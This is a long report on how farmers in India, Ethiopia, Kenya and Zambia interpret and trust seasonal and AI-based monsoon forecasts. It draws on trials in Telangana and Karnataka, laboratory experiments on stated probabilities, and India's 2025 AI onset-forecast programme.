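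On the existing evidence, farmers probably gave the forecast too little weight for its stated accuracy, but nobody can say how much of that was a mistake. To find out, researchers would need to ask farmers for their beliefs right after they heard the forecast, before other news could reach them. They would also need to ask how far farmers believed the claimed record and which rains they counted as the monsoon. Repeating the bean exercise with people who had heard nothing new would show how much of the variation in answers is noise.

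### Herders and an official forecast

Luseno and colleagues (2003) and Lybbert and colleagues (2007) studied herders in southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya. The minority who received seasonal forecasts revised their expectations in response, though with a consistent bias towards optimism, and few of them changed what they did. This was not necessarily underreliance. A forecast months ahead may add little for a herder, who can wait to see where the rain falls and then move her animals there. A cotton farmer in Telangana, by contrast, has to commit her land and money before the season is under way.

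Farmers elsewhere in India have had a much worse forecast. The India Meteorological Department predicts total monsoon rainfall, but over most of the country its regional forecasts have a correlation with actual rainfall of only about 0.2, or even a negative one (Rosenzweig and Udry 2019, cited by Burlig and colleagues). Rosenzweig and Udry found in *Forecasting Profitability* (2013) that farmers' investments responded more strongly to the official forecast where it had more skill, and not at all where it had none.

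This is encouraging evidence about appropriate reliance, because those farmers seem to have learned over many seasons how reliable the forecast was where they lived, without anyone giving them a calibration chart. The Telangana farmers had a better forecast but no experience of it, only a sheet of paper describing its record. That may be why they changed their beliefs less than the stated accuracy would justify. But one Indian study measured planting-stage investment and the other measured beliefs, so they cannot prove this explanation.

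### The $560 claim

In August 2026, newspapers reported that AI weather forecasts had saved small farmers in Telangana as much as $560, quoting the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). According to *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026), the World Bank report credits an "AI weather forecasting system" with these savings and with leading other farmers to raise their spending by as much as a third.

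The claim almost certainly comes from this trial. The World Bank cites the 2025 paper by Burlig and colleagues for the benefits of AI-generated forecasts in Telangana. Both figures also match *How can better monsoon forecasts help farmers in India to adapt*, the International Growth Centre's January 2025 account of an earlier draft. In that draft, farmers who got bad news had net savings more than $560 higher than similar control farmers, and farmers who got good news spent over a third more.

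The latest version supports a weaker claim. Across all farmers, the forecast raised net savings (savings minus debts) by an estimated $184, with a 95% interval from a loss of about $100 to a gain of about $470. For farmers who received the forecast and got bad news, the estimate is $422, and its interval also includes zero. Most of the overall change came from lower debt. The result does not mean that farmers avoided $560 of costs. For comparison, the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) lists four other randomised trials that found gains in farm profits or cost savings of $5 to $141 per farmer.

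Deccan Chronicle reported that some farmers had cut their costs by a third when the forecast was favourable, but in the trial, farmers who got good news spent more.

Burlig and colleagues describe the forecast as a statistical method for finding tipping points in climate data, so it was also not an AI system in the usual sense. Telangana now has an AI weather advisory, but its forecasts come from a different model, built by Indian government institutes (Evidence Action, *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*). The trial is good evidence that farmers can use an accurate onset forecast, and that should hold whatever method produces it, but the trial does not show how accurate any AI forecast is.

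### One season with a correct forecast

The trial's main limitation is that the forecast came true. The rain arrived in the predicted window, the dry spell followed, and the rain picked up again after 29 June. Farmers said they trusted the forecast substantially more after the monsoon arrived than on the day they received it.

Some of that rise was reasonable. Suppose a farmer initially thought it equally likely that the forecast was right 73% of the time, as claimed, or that it was no better than naming the average date. One correct season should raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to between 60% and 73%, depending on how often the average date would have been right.

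Farmers also seem to have judged the forecast only on what it had predicted. Those who lost crops to the July flood rated their trust in it at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 among the other farmers. In Ceará, by contrast, farmers were angry at the forecasting agency partly because of decisions about seed and credit that others had made.

These results don't show how farmers would respond to a wrong forecast, and some forecasts will be wrong. At 73% accuracy, the chance of at least one miss in three seasons is about 61%. Farmers who had expanded because of a favourable forecast would be the most exposed if the rain then arrived weeks late. They would have spent nearly a third more on a season that turned out much as they had originally feared.

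## Karnataka, India: coffee farmers after a false alarm

In 2024 a telephone service in Karnataka began giving coffee farmers a new rain forecast every five days. Unlike the forecast in the Telangana trial, some of these were wrong. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, used the errors to measure how farmers react to a false alarm. They had already tested some of the same farmers in games where the researchers set the odds of rain.

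Karnataka grows over 70% of India's coffee, mainly in three districts where rainfall is heavy and varies a lot over short distances. Before the games, 91% of the farmers said they already received weather forecasts, but only about a third trusted them. They had some reason for doubt. For example, one website's forecast for the town of Somwarpet was really for an airport in the next state.

The Coffee Board of India runs the new service with Precision Development (PxD), an organisation that sends farmers advice by phone. Two of the study's three authors work for PxD.

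### Games with fair odds

In July and August 2023, 1,212 farmers played two games. In the first, they advised an imaginary vendor where to sell goods such as hot tea, which sells better in the rain. A farmer might hear that one market had a 60% chance of rain and another a 90% chance. She picked a market and staked one to five points on it. The researchers drew the weather at random from the stated odds, and she won her stake if it rained and lost it if it didn't. Some goods needed dry weather, so she couldn't succeed just by picking the market with the higher chance of rain. Each point was worth one rupee, and a player could earn up to 110 rupees from the two games, on top of a gift worth 150 rupees.

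Farmers chose the better market 87.5% of the time when the previous round's forecast had come true, and about three percentage points less often when it had not. Their average stake also fell, from 4.2 points to 3.9.

A farmer who suspected that the game was unfair might sensibly have staked less, but she still had no good reason to pick the worse market. If the forecasts contained any information, the market with a 90% chance of rain was the better place to sell tea, and if they contained none, she lost nothing by choosing it. The three-point drop is therefore a mistake, but a small one of about one extra bad choice in 33 rounds.

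In the second game, players decided whether to irrigate coffee before it flowered or wait for rain, and whether to spread fertiliser or hold off in case heavy rain washed it away. They made each decision once using their own knowledge of local rainfall and twice with a forecast. The forecasts gave probabilities from 10% to 90%. A choice that suited the weather earned five points and any other choice lost five, so the decision threshold was 50%.

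Farmers used the stated odds in their decisions. When the forecast chance rose from 10% to 90%, they became about 53 percentage points more likely to change the irrigation decision they had made without a forecast, and 24 points more likely to change their fertiliser decision. After a forecast error, they were less sure that a forecast event would happen, even when the stated odds were the same.

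Finally, the researchers asked each farmer what she would pay for the real service, using a procedure that gave her no reason to overstate or understate the amount. They told her that its forecasts had correctly predicted rain 92% or 96% of the time, depending on her district. Farmers offered 26 rupees a month on average, about three times the cost of running the service per farmer. Those who had seen a false alarm in the games offered about 2.7 rupees less, or a tenth. This is another overreaction, because the false alarms in the games were random draws, unrelated to how well anyone can forecast rain in Karnataka.

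### What happened when real forecasts failed

The service started in April 2024 with the farmers who had played the games, and by August it covered more than 27,000 farmers. Each call gave a forecast for an area about 18 km across. In some villages, chosen at random, farmers heard both the chance of rain and the expected amount, such as 70% and one inch. In others, they heard only the amount.

The researchers counted a false alarm when the underlying forecast gave at least a 50% chance of rain and satellite data then showed none for five days. Even when the stated odds are sound, which forecasts fail is largely luck, so comparing what farmers did after accurate and failed forecasts is close to an experiment.

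Farmers answered about 61% of calls when the last forecast had been right. After a false alarm, the answer rate was 9.2 percentage points lower, a fall of 15%. Surendra and colleagues give this figure in their introduction, but when they compared each farmer only with herself at other times, the fall was 4.5 points, or about 7%. This comparison removes lasting differences between farmers, such as a tendency to ignore the phone in places where forecasts also fail more often. It may also remove part of the real effect if an early error makes a farmer permanently less likely to answer, so the true fall could be anywhere between the two estimates.

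A miss lowered the answer rate by 3.4 points in the same within-farmer comparison. There were few misses because most of the calls came during the monsoon.

A false alarm also means five dry days, and dry weather might itself change how often farmers answer the phone. The researchers adjusted for recent rain, and any remaining bias would probably work against their finding, because dry weather seems to make farmers want more information. In earlier years, calls to PxD's advice hotline rose by 29% after an unusually dry week in the monsoon. A more serious limitation is that everyone in an area hears the same forecast, so the 27,000 farmers provide only 21 separate histories of forecast errors.

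Farmers can miss a call because they are busy, so the researchers also surveyed about 500 users of the service by phone. Of those whose last forecast had been right, 54% said they had relied on the service for a decision in the past month. The share was 14.5 points lower after a false alarm. Reported trust was only three points lower, which could be chance, but the difference was 12 points when the researchers also counted forecasts that had overestimated the rainfall.

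The table shows the drop in answered calls by group, in percentage points. Most of these figures are closer to the larger of the two overall estimates than to the smaller, so the differences between groups are more informative than the size of each drop.

| Group | Drop after a false alarm | Comparison group | Drop after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the chance of rain as well as the amount | 9.8 | Heard only the amount | 8.3 |
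| Had an error in the first five forecasts | 12.9 | Had none | 8.3 |
| Risk-averse | 12.4 | Less risk-averse | 9.4 |
| Grew Arabica, the more weather-sensitive coffee | 12.5 | Did not grow Arabica | 7.2 |
| No working irrigation | 10.2 | Working irrigation | 8.6 |
| Lived where rainfall is steadier | 11.1 | Lived where it is more variable | 6.2 |

### Reasonable learning or too much distrust?

It was reasonable for farmers to lose some trust, especially since the service's welcome call had told them how often past forecasts had correctly predicted rain. Suppose a farmer thinks it equally likely that the service is right 92% of the time, as it claimed in one district, and that it is right only half the time. By the Bayesian benchmark, a single error should lower her confidence in the claim from 50% to 14%. If the service had claimed to be right 70% of the time, the same error should have lowered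 her confidence only to 38%. The 92% claim is also less impressive than it sounds, since someone who always forecast rain during the monsoon might do nearly as well.

The benchmark also predicts that an error will matter less after a good start. If the farmer's first five forecasts come true, she should be 95% confident, and one error then lowers that to 77%. This 18-point drop is half as large as if the error had come first. In Karnataka, the reaction to a false alarm was 36% smaller among farmers whose first five forecasts had all been right. Answering a call is not the same as believing a forecast, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the farmers' behaviour is consistent with ordinary learning.

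Surendra and colleagues make the stronger claim that early outcomes matter more than later ones, even when the overall record is the same. The order would not matter to a Bayesian farmer, who would end up at 77% whether one error came before or after five successes.

In the researchers' model, trust is a running average of past outcomes, and the outcome of forecast number t gets a weight of θ/t. If θ is 1, all outcomes end up counting equally. Their simulations set θ to 0.2, which makes the first outcome count almost seven times as much as the tenth. That would be far too much weight on first impressions, but the researchers chose 0.2 as an illustration and did not estimate it from the farmers' behaviour.

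The evidence for the stronger claim is limited. The analysis adjusts for how a farmer's record of correct forecasts affects her general willingness to answer, but not for how that record affects her reaction to an error. Farmers with a clean start may have had a better record when the error came. Many of them may also have joined in the middle of the monsoon, when rain is easy to predict. A bad start also had only a small lasting effect on calls, lowering the share of later calls farmers answered by about one percentage point if their first forecast was a false alarm.

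An early error can also cause a lasting loss of trust even when a farmer reasons correctly. If she stops answering the phone, she hears fewer of the correct forecasts that would have restored her trust.

The strongest sign of excessive distrust in the real service is that a false alarm discouraged farmers about equally whether or not they had heard the odds. By the benchmark, those who had heard the odds should have lost much less trust in the forecaster. Perhaps farmers did not take in the percentage over the phone, or perhaps most false alarms followed forecasts of 80% or 90%, for which the benchmark predicts a smaller difference between the groups.

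The larger reactions among farmers with more at stake are harder to judge. An error is the same evidence about the forecaster whether or not a farmer has irrigation. A farmer who depends on rain needs more confidence before she acts on a forecast, so she could reasonably stop acting on it sooner. But she also has more to gain from a good forecast, and answering the phone takes a minute at most, so listening and discounting what she hears would usually serve her better than not listening. However, she may simply have noticed the error more, since a farmer with irrigation has less reason to remember whether the predicted rain arrived.

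### Explaining the odds

The researchers tried two ways of teaching farmers about probability. Not all the published summaries cover both, so they can seem to disagree.

Before the games, some farmers watched 13.5 minutes of video that covered climate change and then explained probability. They were about six percentage points more likely to pass a short test than farmers who had seen only the climate part, but they did not score measurably higher in the games. PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024), an early account of the results, reports that farmers who had watched the probability video did better at first but lost the advantage after false alarms. In an abstract of the working paper that PxD still posts, Surendra and colleagues cover only the games, and so describe the training as having "limited impact".

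The full paper, from January 2025, also reports a test within the real service. In 391 villages that received probabilistic forecasts, the researchers chose about half at random for extra calls every two weeks from mid-August to mid-October 2024. The calls explained that an 80% chance of rain means it will rain eight times out of ten, and that rain is very likely but not guaranteed.

These calls softened the effect of errors, but they also lowered farmers' overall answer rate for forecast calls by about three percentage points. PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, an entry in the organisation's register of experiments, mentions only this drop and calls the effects "muted".

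In the full paper's estimates, the extra calls reduced the share of calls answered by 7.7 points for a farmer who had been sent no wrong forecasts. The softening effect offset about 0.7 points of that drop for every ten-point rise in the share of forecasts that were wrong. Even if every forecast had been wrong, it would have offset only 7.4 points, so the explanations did not lead farmers to answer more of their calls at any error rate.

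The extra calls also made farmers less likely to answer PxD's calls with ordinary farming advice, which contained no forecasts. This suggests that they were tired of being called, and that the explanation may not have been at fault. In a survey of about 350 farmers, though, those who got the explanations were eight percentage points less likely to say they trusted weather forecasts in general. Some may have trusted forecasts too much before, in which case the reminder that forecasts can fail worked as intended. But nobody measured whether the remaining trust was better placed, for example whether farmers had become more willing to act on a 90% forecast than on a 60% one.

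### Stated odds in the laboratory

Laboratory studies are more favourable to stated probabilities. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) state their main claim in their title, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which Joslyn supervised, describes an experiment on this question in detail.

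In the experiment, 304 University of Washington students each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 imaginary winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. Salting therefore cost less on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Students earned one real dollar for every $1,000 they finished with beyond what salting every night would have left them.

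For half the days, LeClerc raised the typical forecast error from about 3°F to about 6.5°F. The table covers students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Losses are the average game money lost per decision, compared with the best possible choices, and trust is rated from 1 to 5.

| What students saw | Loss with accurate forecasts | Loss with errors doubled | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
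| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice on whether to salt | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percent chance of freezing | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and number of days in 100 that freeze | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Students who saw the odds made better decisions, and larger forecast errors hurt them less, partly because they responded to those errors by salting more often. That is the careful response, because a damaging freeze is more likely when a predicted 34°F could easily turn out to be 25°F. On a set of nights when salting was the right choice under both kinds of forecast, students who saw the odds raised their salting from 64% to 72% as the errors grew. The others cut theirs from 63% to 58%, even though the risk was greater.

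The odds did not clearly protect trust, however. Students who saw them trusted the forecasts more throughout, but when the errors doubled, their trust did not fall significantly less than other students' trust. The odds also did not improve decisions among students who saw the poor forecasts first. These students later rated the accurate forecasts at 2.4, compared with 2.9 among students who had started with the accurate ones. Both results resemble those in Karnataka, where hearing the odds did not soften farmers' reaction to a false alarm and a bad start made later errors more damaging.

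The two settings also differ. The students were about 19 on average, read the odds on a screen and completed a simulated winter in one sitting. Coffee farmers heard the odds by phone and waited days for each result. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that the benefits of numerical odds do not depend on higher education, and the farmers' good choices in the games support this. But understanding the odds in a game with instant results may not help a farmer much in deciding whether to answer the phone after a week without rain.

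LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether fewer false alarms would make people more likely to follow advice. They used a similar salting task, in which a computer gave advice with a different false-alarm rate for each group. Lowering the rate slightly did not make people follow the advice significantly more. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Very low rates probably did so because avoiding nearly all false alarms means not recommending salting on many nights when it would be worth the cost. When the forecast included the odds, people followed the advice more and made better decisions.

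Psychologists have also studied whether people react more harshly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster, an effect they called algorithm aversion. Later results only partly support this. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) did not find a general preference for human advice, but found that bad advice reduced reliance on a machine more than on a person.

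The evidence from Karnataka cannot show whether farmers react differently to a false alarm from a machine than to one from a person, because no comparison group received the same forecasts under a person's name. The farmers may not have thought of the forecaster as a machine, since the calls came from a service that many already used for advice from the Coffee Board's agronomists. Farmers in Ceará forgave rain prophets more easily than the state agency, but resentment over seed and credit makes that comparison hard to interpret too.

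### Climate change and faith in forecasts

Surendra and colleagues report that farmers use forecasts more, and tolerate errors better, when they are aware of climate change. Only the finding about use comes from a randomised comparison. More than six months after watching a 5.5-minute video about climate change and coffee, farmers were three percentage points more likely than the control group to answer at least one forecast call, though 95% of the control group also did so. The video had no significant effect on the share of calls farmers answered.

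The claim about tolerance is based on a comparison between areas, in which a false alarm put farmers off less where rainfall had varied more since 2000. But the service covered only 11 administrative areas, which differ in many other ways, and rainfall records do not measure what farmers think about climate change. A simpler explanation is that people used to erratic rain expect any forecaster to be wrong sometimes, so one error changes their opinion of the forecaster less.

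Surveys from other countries suggest the opposite. *Perceived links between climate change and weather forecast accuracy* (Guido, Lopus and colleagues, 2021) reports on surveys of 1,084 small farmers in Zambia, 601 in Kenya and 294 in Jamaica. Nearly all had noticed changes in the climate, and between 70% and 80% in each country said the weather was becoming harder to predict. In Zambia, 43% thought climate change affected the accuracy of weather forecasts and 25% thought it did not. Those who saw an effect were much less likely to use forecasts, even among farmers who rated the forecasts as mostly or always accurate.

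These are associations, so they do not show that worry about the climate led anyone to ignore forecasts. Farmers who already ignored forecasts may have cited climate change to explain why. Guido and colleagues think many farmers confuse climate with weather, since five-day forecasts worldwide have improved for decades while the planet warmed. But a Zambian farmer who thinks her forecast is poor could still be right. Zambia has 41 official weather stations for an area larger than France, and no one has published an assessment of how good its forecasts are.

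The findings from India and Zambia can both be true, because a changing climate can affect a farmer's confidence in both her own expectations and the forecast. By the formula used for Telangana, a farmer whose typical error equals the forecaster's should give each source half the weight. If erratic seasons double her own error and leave the forecaster's unchanged, she should give the forecast 80% of the weight. If she believes they have doubled the forecaster's error too, she should still give each source half. The video in Karnataka presented forecasts as a way to cope with less predictable rain, which encourages farmers to conclude that only their own expectations have become less reliable. Many Zambian farmers seem to have come closer to concluding that forecasts have become less reliable too, but 52% said weather forecasts mattered more to them than in the past, and 16% said they mattered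 less.

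## AI monsoon forecasts sent to 38 million Indian farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The forecasts gave probabilities for when continuous rain would begin in the farmer's area, and the ministry updated them weekly. The forecasters have published their method in detail, but much less evidence is available on how farmers interpreted the messages.

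### The 2024 pilot

The ministry had tried sending forecasts by text the year before. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, an entry in the organisation's register of experiments, describes two kinds of message. About 8.6 million farmers in five states got a forecast of total rainfall from June to September, made by the India Meteorological Department (IMD). In Telangana, 850,000 farmers got a forecast of the monsoon's starting date from the Potsdam institute whose method the Telangana trial had used. About 400,000 farmers got both, so the pilot reached about nine million people. The figure usually given, 9.45 million, counts those farmers twice.

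In PxD's *Scaling Insights* (2025), 90% of 339 farmers surveyed by phone found the forecasts helpful for planting decisions, but only 39% had used them to decide when to plant and 30% to decide which crops to grow. The survey had no comparison group, although PxD and its partners had randomly chosen some farmers in the pilot to receive no rainfall forecast, and these farmers could have served as one. They also sent the onset forecast to 30% of farmers in some sub-districts and 90% in others, which could show whether the news spread between neighbours. The trial register describes follow-up surveys of up to 23,000 farmers but gives no results.

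### Why Kerala is a poor guide

Until 2025, the official forecast of the monsoon's onset covered only Kerala, in the far south. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the choice of AI models for the 2025 programme, reports that farmers in the Telangana study would hear that the monsoon had reached Kerala and then often wait for the rain to reach them. Many people assume that the monsoon moves north from Kerala at about the same pace each year.

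The date the monsoon reaches a given farm depends on when it arrives in Kerala and how long it takes to travel from there, and it can stall on the way. In 2025 it reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and newspapers reported an early monsoon. By 29 May it had stopped advancing, and it did not move again for more than two weeks. A farmer further north who had counted on early rain could have sown far too soon.

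Aitken and colleagues report that the monsoon's onset date in Kerala has little correlation with onset dates in the rest of the country. Suppose the correlation is 0.2, and the onset date where a farmer lives has a standard deviation of 20 days, as in Telangana. Knowing the Kerala date exactly would reduce that standard deviation to 19.6 days, which is too small a change to be of practical use to her.

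IMD declares the monsoon's arrival on meteorological grounds, while a farmer wants to know when she can sow without losing the crop to a dry spell. The 2025 system therefore defined onset by local rain. Onset is the first day of a five-day wet spell with at least the usual rainfall for such a spell in that area, provided that no ten-day period in the next 30 days has less than 5 mm. In focus groups, farmers generally did not regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so the forecasters counted only dates after the monsoon's declared arrival in Kerala.

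The definition suits the decision, but it means nobody can confirm an onset until a month after it happens. A farmer who has just had five wet days cannot tell whether the monsoon has begun or this is a false start.

### How the system makes a forecast

The system divides the farming area into 32 squares, each about 200 km across. For each square, it uses three steps to estimate the chance of the monsoon starting in each of the next four weeks and the chance of it starting later.

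1. **Two AI models forecast the rain.** Google's NeuralGCM combines physical equations for the motion of the atmosphere with neural networks for processes that the equations do not resolve. The forecasters used 30 runs of the model, which together give a range of possible outcomes. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learned entirely from data, and the version in this system gives a single forecast.
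2. **A statistical model estimates what a farmer would already expect.** It starts from onset dates in 124 years of rain-gauge records and smooths them into a curve of probabilities. As the season goes on without an onset, it rules out the dates that have passed and shifts their probability to the dates that remain.
3. **A regression combines the two.** It takes the farmer's expected odds for each week, along with the wettest five days and the driest ten days that each AI model predicts. From past seasons, it estimates how much weight each of these deserves.

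Aitken and colleagues give an example of the second step for an area around 18°N. In the historical record, the chance of onset in the week after 26 June is 9%. If the rains have not begun by 26 June, the chance is 42%. The two figures imply that onset has already happened by that date in about 79 years out of 100. It comes during the following week in nine of the other 21 or so, which is a little over 40%.

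The third step is needed because the AI models cannot forecast onset directly. To determine whether a wet spell in 15 days will be a true onset, a model would have to predict rainfall 45 days ahead, and no current model can do that with useful accuracy. The regression compensates by giving a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when wet spells tend to last. It can also give an AI model's forecast more weight than the historical record for next week's rain, and less weight than the record for the fourth week's.

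The regression also calibrates the forecast probabilities. NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident. When most of its runs agreed on an onset, onset happened less often than the runs implied. Because the regression is fitted to observed onsets, its probabilities matched how often onset occurred well, both for 2000–2024 and for an earlier test period.

### How good the forecasts were

Aitken and colleagues consider a forecast worth sending only if it improves on what farmers would expect anyway. The AI models did not meet this standard on their own more than a week ahead. The simple model of farmers' expectations did better than NeuralGCM's raw output, and at longer range it beat even a calibrated version on some measures. An AI forecast could therefore improve on the historical average and still be less informative than a farmer's own expectations from watching the sky.

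The blend did improve on both. The table shows its skill by the Brier score.

| Forecasts tested | Compared with the fixed historical odds | Compared with a farmer's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | About 25% better | About 15% better |
| 2000–2024, up to four weeks ahead | 5–10% better overall | Better, by less each week |
| 1965–1978 | Better | Better up to three weeks ahead |
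| 2025, as sent to farmers | About 20% better | Better |

Most of the benefit comes in the last week before the rain, which is late for choosing a crop or renting land but still useful for deciding when to sow. Even a small gain three or four weeks ahead is unusual, because the best weather models have almost no skill in predicting weekly rainfall at that range.

These scores could somewhat overstate how good the forecasts are. The forecasters estimated the regression's roughly 150 coefficients from only 25 seasons, and neighbouring squares share much of their weather. They guarded against overfitting by testing each year with a regression fitted to the other years, but the AI models had already learned from weather data for most of those years. The gains were smaller in 1965 to 1978, which is a cleaner test in that respect. However, the models also had less information about the starting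 state of the atmosphere in those years, before satellites, so overfitting may not explain all of the drop.

The blend was about as accurate in 2025 as in other years. Its 20% improvement over the historical odds was so large because the monsoon's pause made those odds less accurate. The forecasts indicated the pause about three weeks ahead, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), and farmers had no other forecast of it. This is evidence of skill, but it comes from a single event, and the number of farmers who heard about it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

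Some of the messages also came too late. The ministry sent forecasts for 28 of the 32 squares, since the monsoon had already passed the southernmost ones. In seven of the 28, the monsoon had begun, by the system's definition, before the first message went out. In five more, one message went out one to three days after onset. The ministry kept sending forecasts until IMD declared that the monsoon had covered at least half of a square, which could happen after the farmers' rain had started. Aitken and colleagues leave these late forecasts out of the skill scores, which is reasonable for judging the model, but a farmer who got a forecast of rain that had already come would judge the service more harshly.

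### Why send odds instead of an instruction

Aitken and colleagues argue that a government should give farmers the full odds rather than tell them when to sow, because the forecaster does not know what each farmer stands to gain or lose. Their proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that someone who receives the full odds can always do at least as well as someone who receives only part of that information.

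Suppose the chance that this week's showers will turn into continuous rain is equally often 30%, 50% or 80%. Two farmers would each gain 30 by sowing now if the rain continues. If it stops, one would lose seed worth 20, and the other, who would have to borrow to replant, would lose 70. Their decision thresholds are therefore 40% and 70%. The table shows what each would gain on average per season.

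| What the farmers receive | Farmer with a 40% threshold | Farmer with a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The odds | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| An instruction to sow only when the chance is 80% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| An instruction to sow when the chance is 50% or 80% | 8.3 | −3.3 |

Neither instruction suits both farmers. Under the looser rule, the more cautious farmer could work out that "sow" means an average chance of 65%, which is below her threshold, and ignore the advice. She would then never sow early and would gain nothing, because she could not tell which seasons had an 80% chance.

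The theorem shows only that no farmer will be worse off with the odds than with an instruction. If all farmers had similar thresholds, a well-chosen instruction would serve them just as well. The theorem also assumes that people can use the odds, and Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that understanding varies with wording and context.

Farming advice can add knowledge that the odds do not contain. The Innovation Commission cites a randomised study in Odisha in which weather-based digital advice raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer on average, and by $30 to $47 where there was too much rain. This is a good reason to send advice along with the odds, but the study did not compare the two, so it does not show that advice should replace the odds.

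### When a forecast replaces better knowledge

A farmer who sensibly combines a forecast with what she already knows cannot expect to be worse off for hearing it. But some farmers may simply adopt the stated chance as their own belief, perhaps because they assume the forecaster has already accounted for everything, and they can end up worse off than if they had received no forecast.

The historical odds for 26 June illustrate this. Suppose preparing her field costs a farmer 10 and brings in 40 if the rain comes next week. Preparing it is profitable on average when the chance of rain is above 25%. On her own, she might put the chance near 42% and prepare the field, for an average profit of 6.8. If she receives a text message putting the chance at 9% and believes it, she will wait and lose that profit.

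The 9% forecast is well calibrated in the ordinary sense, because onset comes in that week in 9% of all years. It is harmful because it leaves out something the farmer can see, which is that the rains have not begun. Aitken and colleagues therefore require a forecast to be well calibrated and also to include whatever information farmers assume it includes, so they built farmers' expectations into the blend. They could not include what each farmer knows about her own land, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

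It is unclear how many farmers take forecasts at face value. Farmers in the Telangana trial probably gave their forecasts too little weight. But a forecast that is safe for the most trusting user is also safe for a sceptical one, so the requirement makes sense whichever kind of user is more common.

### Changed decisions as a test of benefit

Aitken and colleagues argue for judging forecasts by the decisions they change, because the obvious alternative, comparing harvests or profits, has two problems.

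A trial that lasts one season shows only one outcome. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and no flood comes, the trial will record the cost of everyone's precautions but none of the losses those precautions would have prevented in a flood. Adding more farmers to the trial would not solve this, because they would all have had the same weather.

Profit can also fall when a farmer becomes better off. In an example from the paper, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, she would earn 81 and 16 instead. Droughts come one year in ten, and at those odds insurance is not worth buying. With a forecast, she can identify the years when the chance of drought is 50% and buy insurance only in those. Her average income falls slightly, from 90 to 89.7. But if her wellbeing is the square root of her income, so that extra money matters more when she is poor,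 her average wellbeing rises from 9 to 9.3. Researchers who measured only income would conclude that the forecast had harmed her.

Measuring decisions avoids both problems. A farmer who understands a sound forecast will change her plan only if she expects to gain. The number who change their plans is therefore a minimum for the number who benefit, since others may benefit in a different year. Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on pests, prices and many other factors.

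All this holds only if farmers understood the message. Suppose 100 farmers have the 70% threshold and the chance of continuous rain is 60%. If they understand the odds, they will all wait, and the count of changed decisions will be zero. If bad wording makes them all think the rain is coming, all 100 will sow. Each then loses 10 on average, but all 100 are counted as having benefited. If the count were used to compare the two wordings, the misleading one would score higher. The Zimbabwean forecast of 1997 would also score very well, because it led many smallholders to leave land unplanted.

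The argument also assumes that one farmer's choice does not affect another's income. That is reasonable for a trial in 100 villages, but less so when tens of millions of people receive similar forecasts, because the price of a crop may fall if many of them switch to it.

Changed decisions would be a much better measure if researchers also tested whether farmers understood the forecasts. They could ask farmers to explain the message in their own words. They could also check whether more farmers acted on an 80% chance than on a 40% one, and whether farmers with more to lose acted less readily. The 2025 forecasts differed between places and weeks, so the programme's records should allow such a comparison.

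### What the messages contained

The forecasts covered only the start of the local monsoon, not total rainfall or when the season would end. The ministry sent them in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bangla and Punjabi by text message and, according to the Innovation Commission, by WhatsApp. In Odisha, the state government also sent them as recorded voice calls.

PxD led the design of the messages, and PxD (2025) describes several rounds of testing with farmers through focus groups and A/B tests, which compare versions of a message by sending them to different people. Farmers in the focus groups found a percentage easier to understand when the message also gave it as a number out of 100, for example "40% (40 out of 100)".

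In 2024, farmers had asked for things that were hard to combine: exact dates, information about how accurate past forecasts had been, and short, simple messages. The 2025 system could give only the odds for whole weeks over a large area, and a text message has little room to explain them. Neither PxD's account nor the Innovation Commission's gives the full wording of a message or the scores from the A/B tests, so outsiders cannot judge how well the final version handled these difficulties.

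The programme's publicity features a farmer from Madhya Pradesh, Parasnath Tiwari, who prepared his land earlier after reading the forecast. He also switched to more profitable crops because the message made him confident that the season would be long enough. When the rain came as predicted, he trusted such forecasts more and told his neighbours about them. The forecast did not cover the end of the season, so he had partly inferred its length himself. That inference may have been sensible, because an earlier start usually means a longer season. But a count of changed decisions would include him whether he had reasoned well or read too much into the message.

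### How many farmers changed their plans

Phone surveys by government call centres in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar provide the main published figure on use of the forecasts. IANS reports that 31–52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions, mostly by changing when they prepared their land or sowed. PIB, the Indian government's press office, gives the same range as a share of surveyed farmers. AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026) also gives the range but doesn't explain whether it spans the two states, different survey rounds or different questions.

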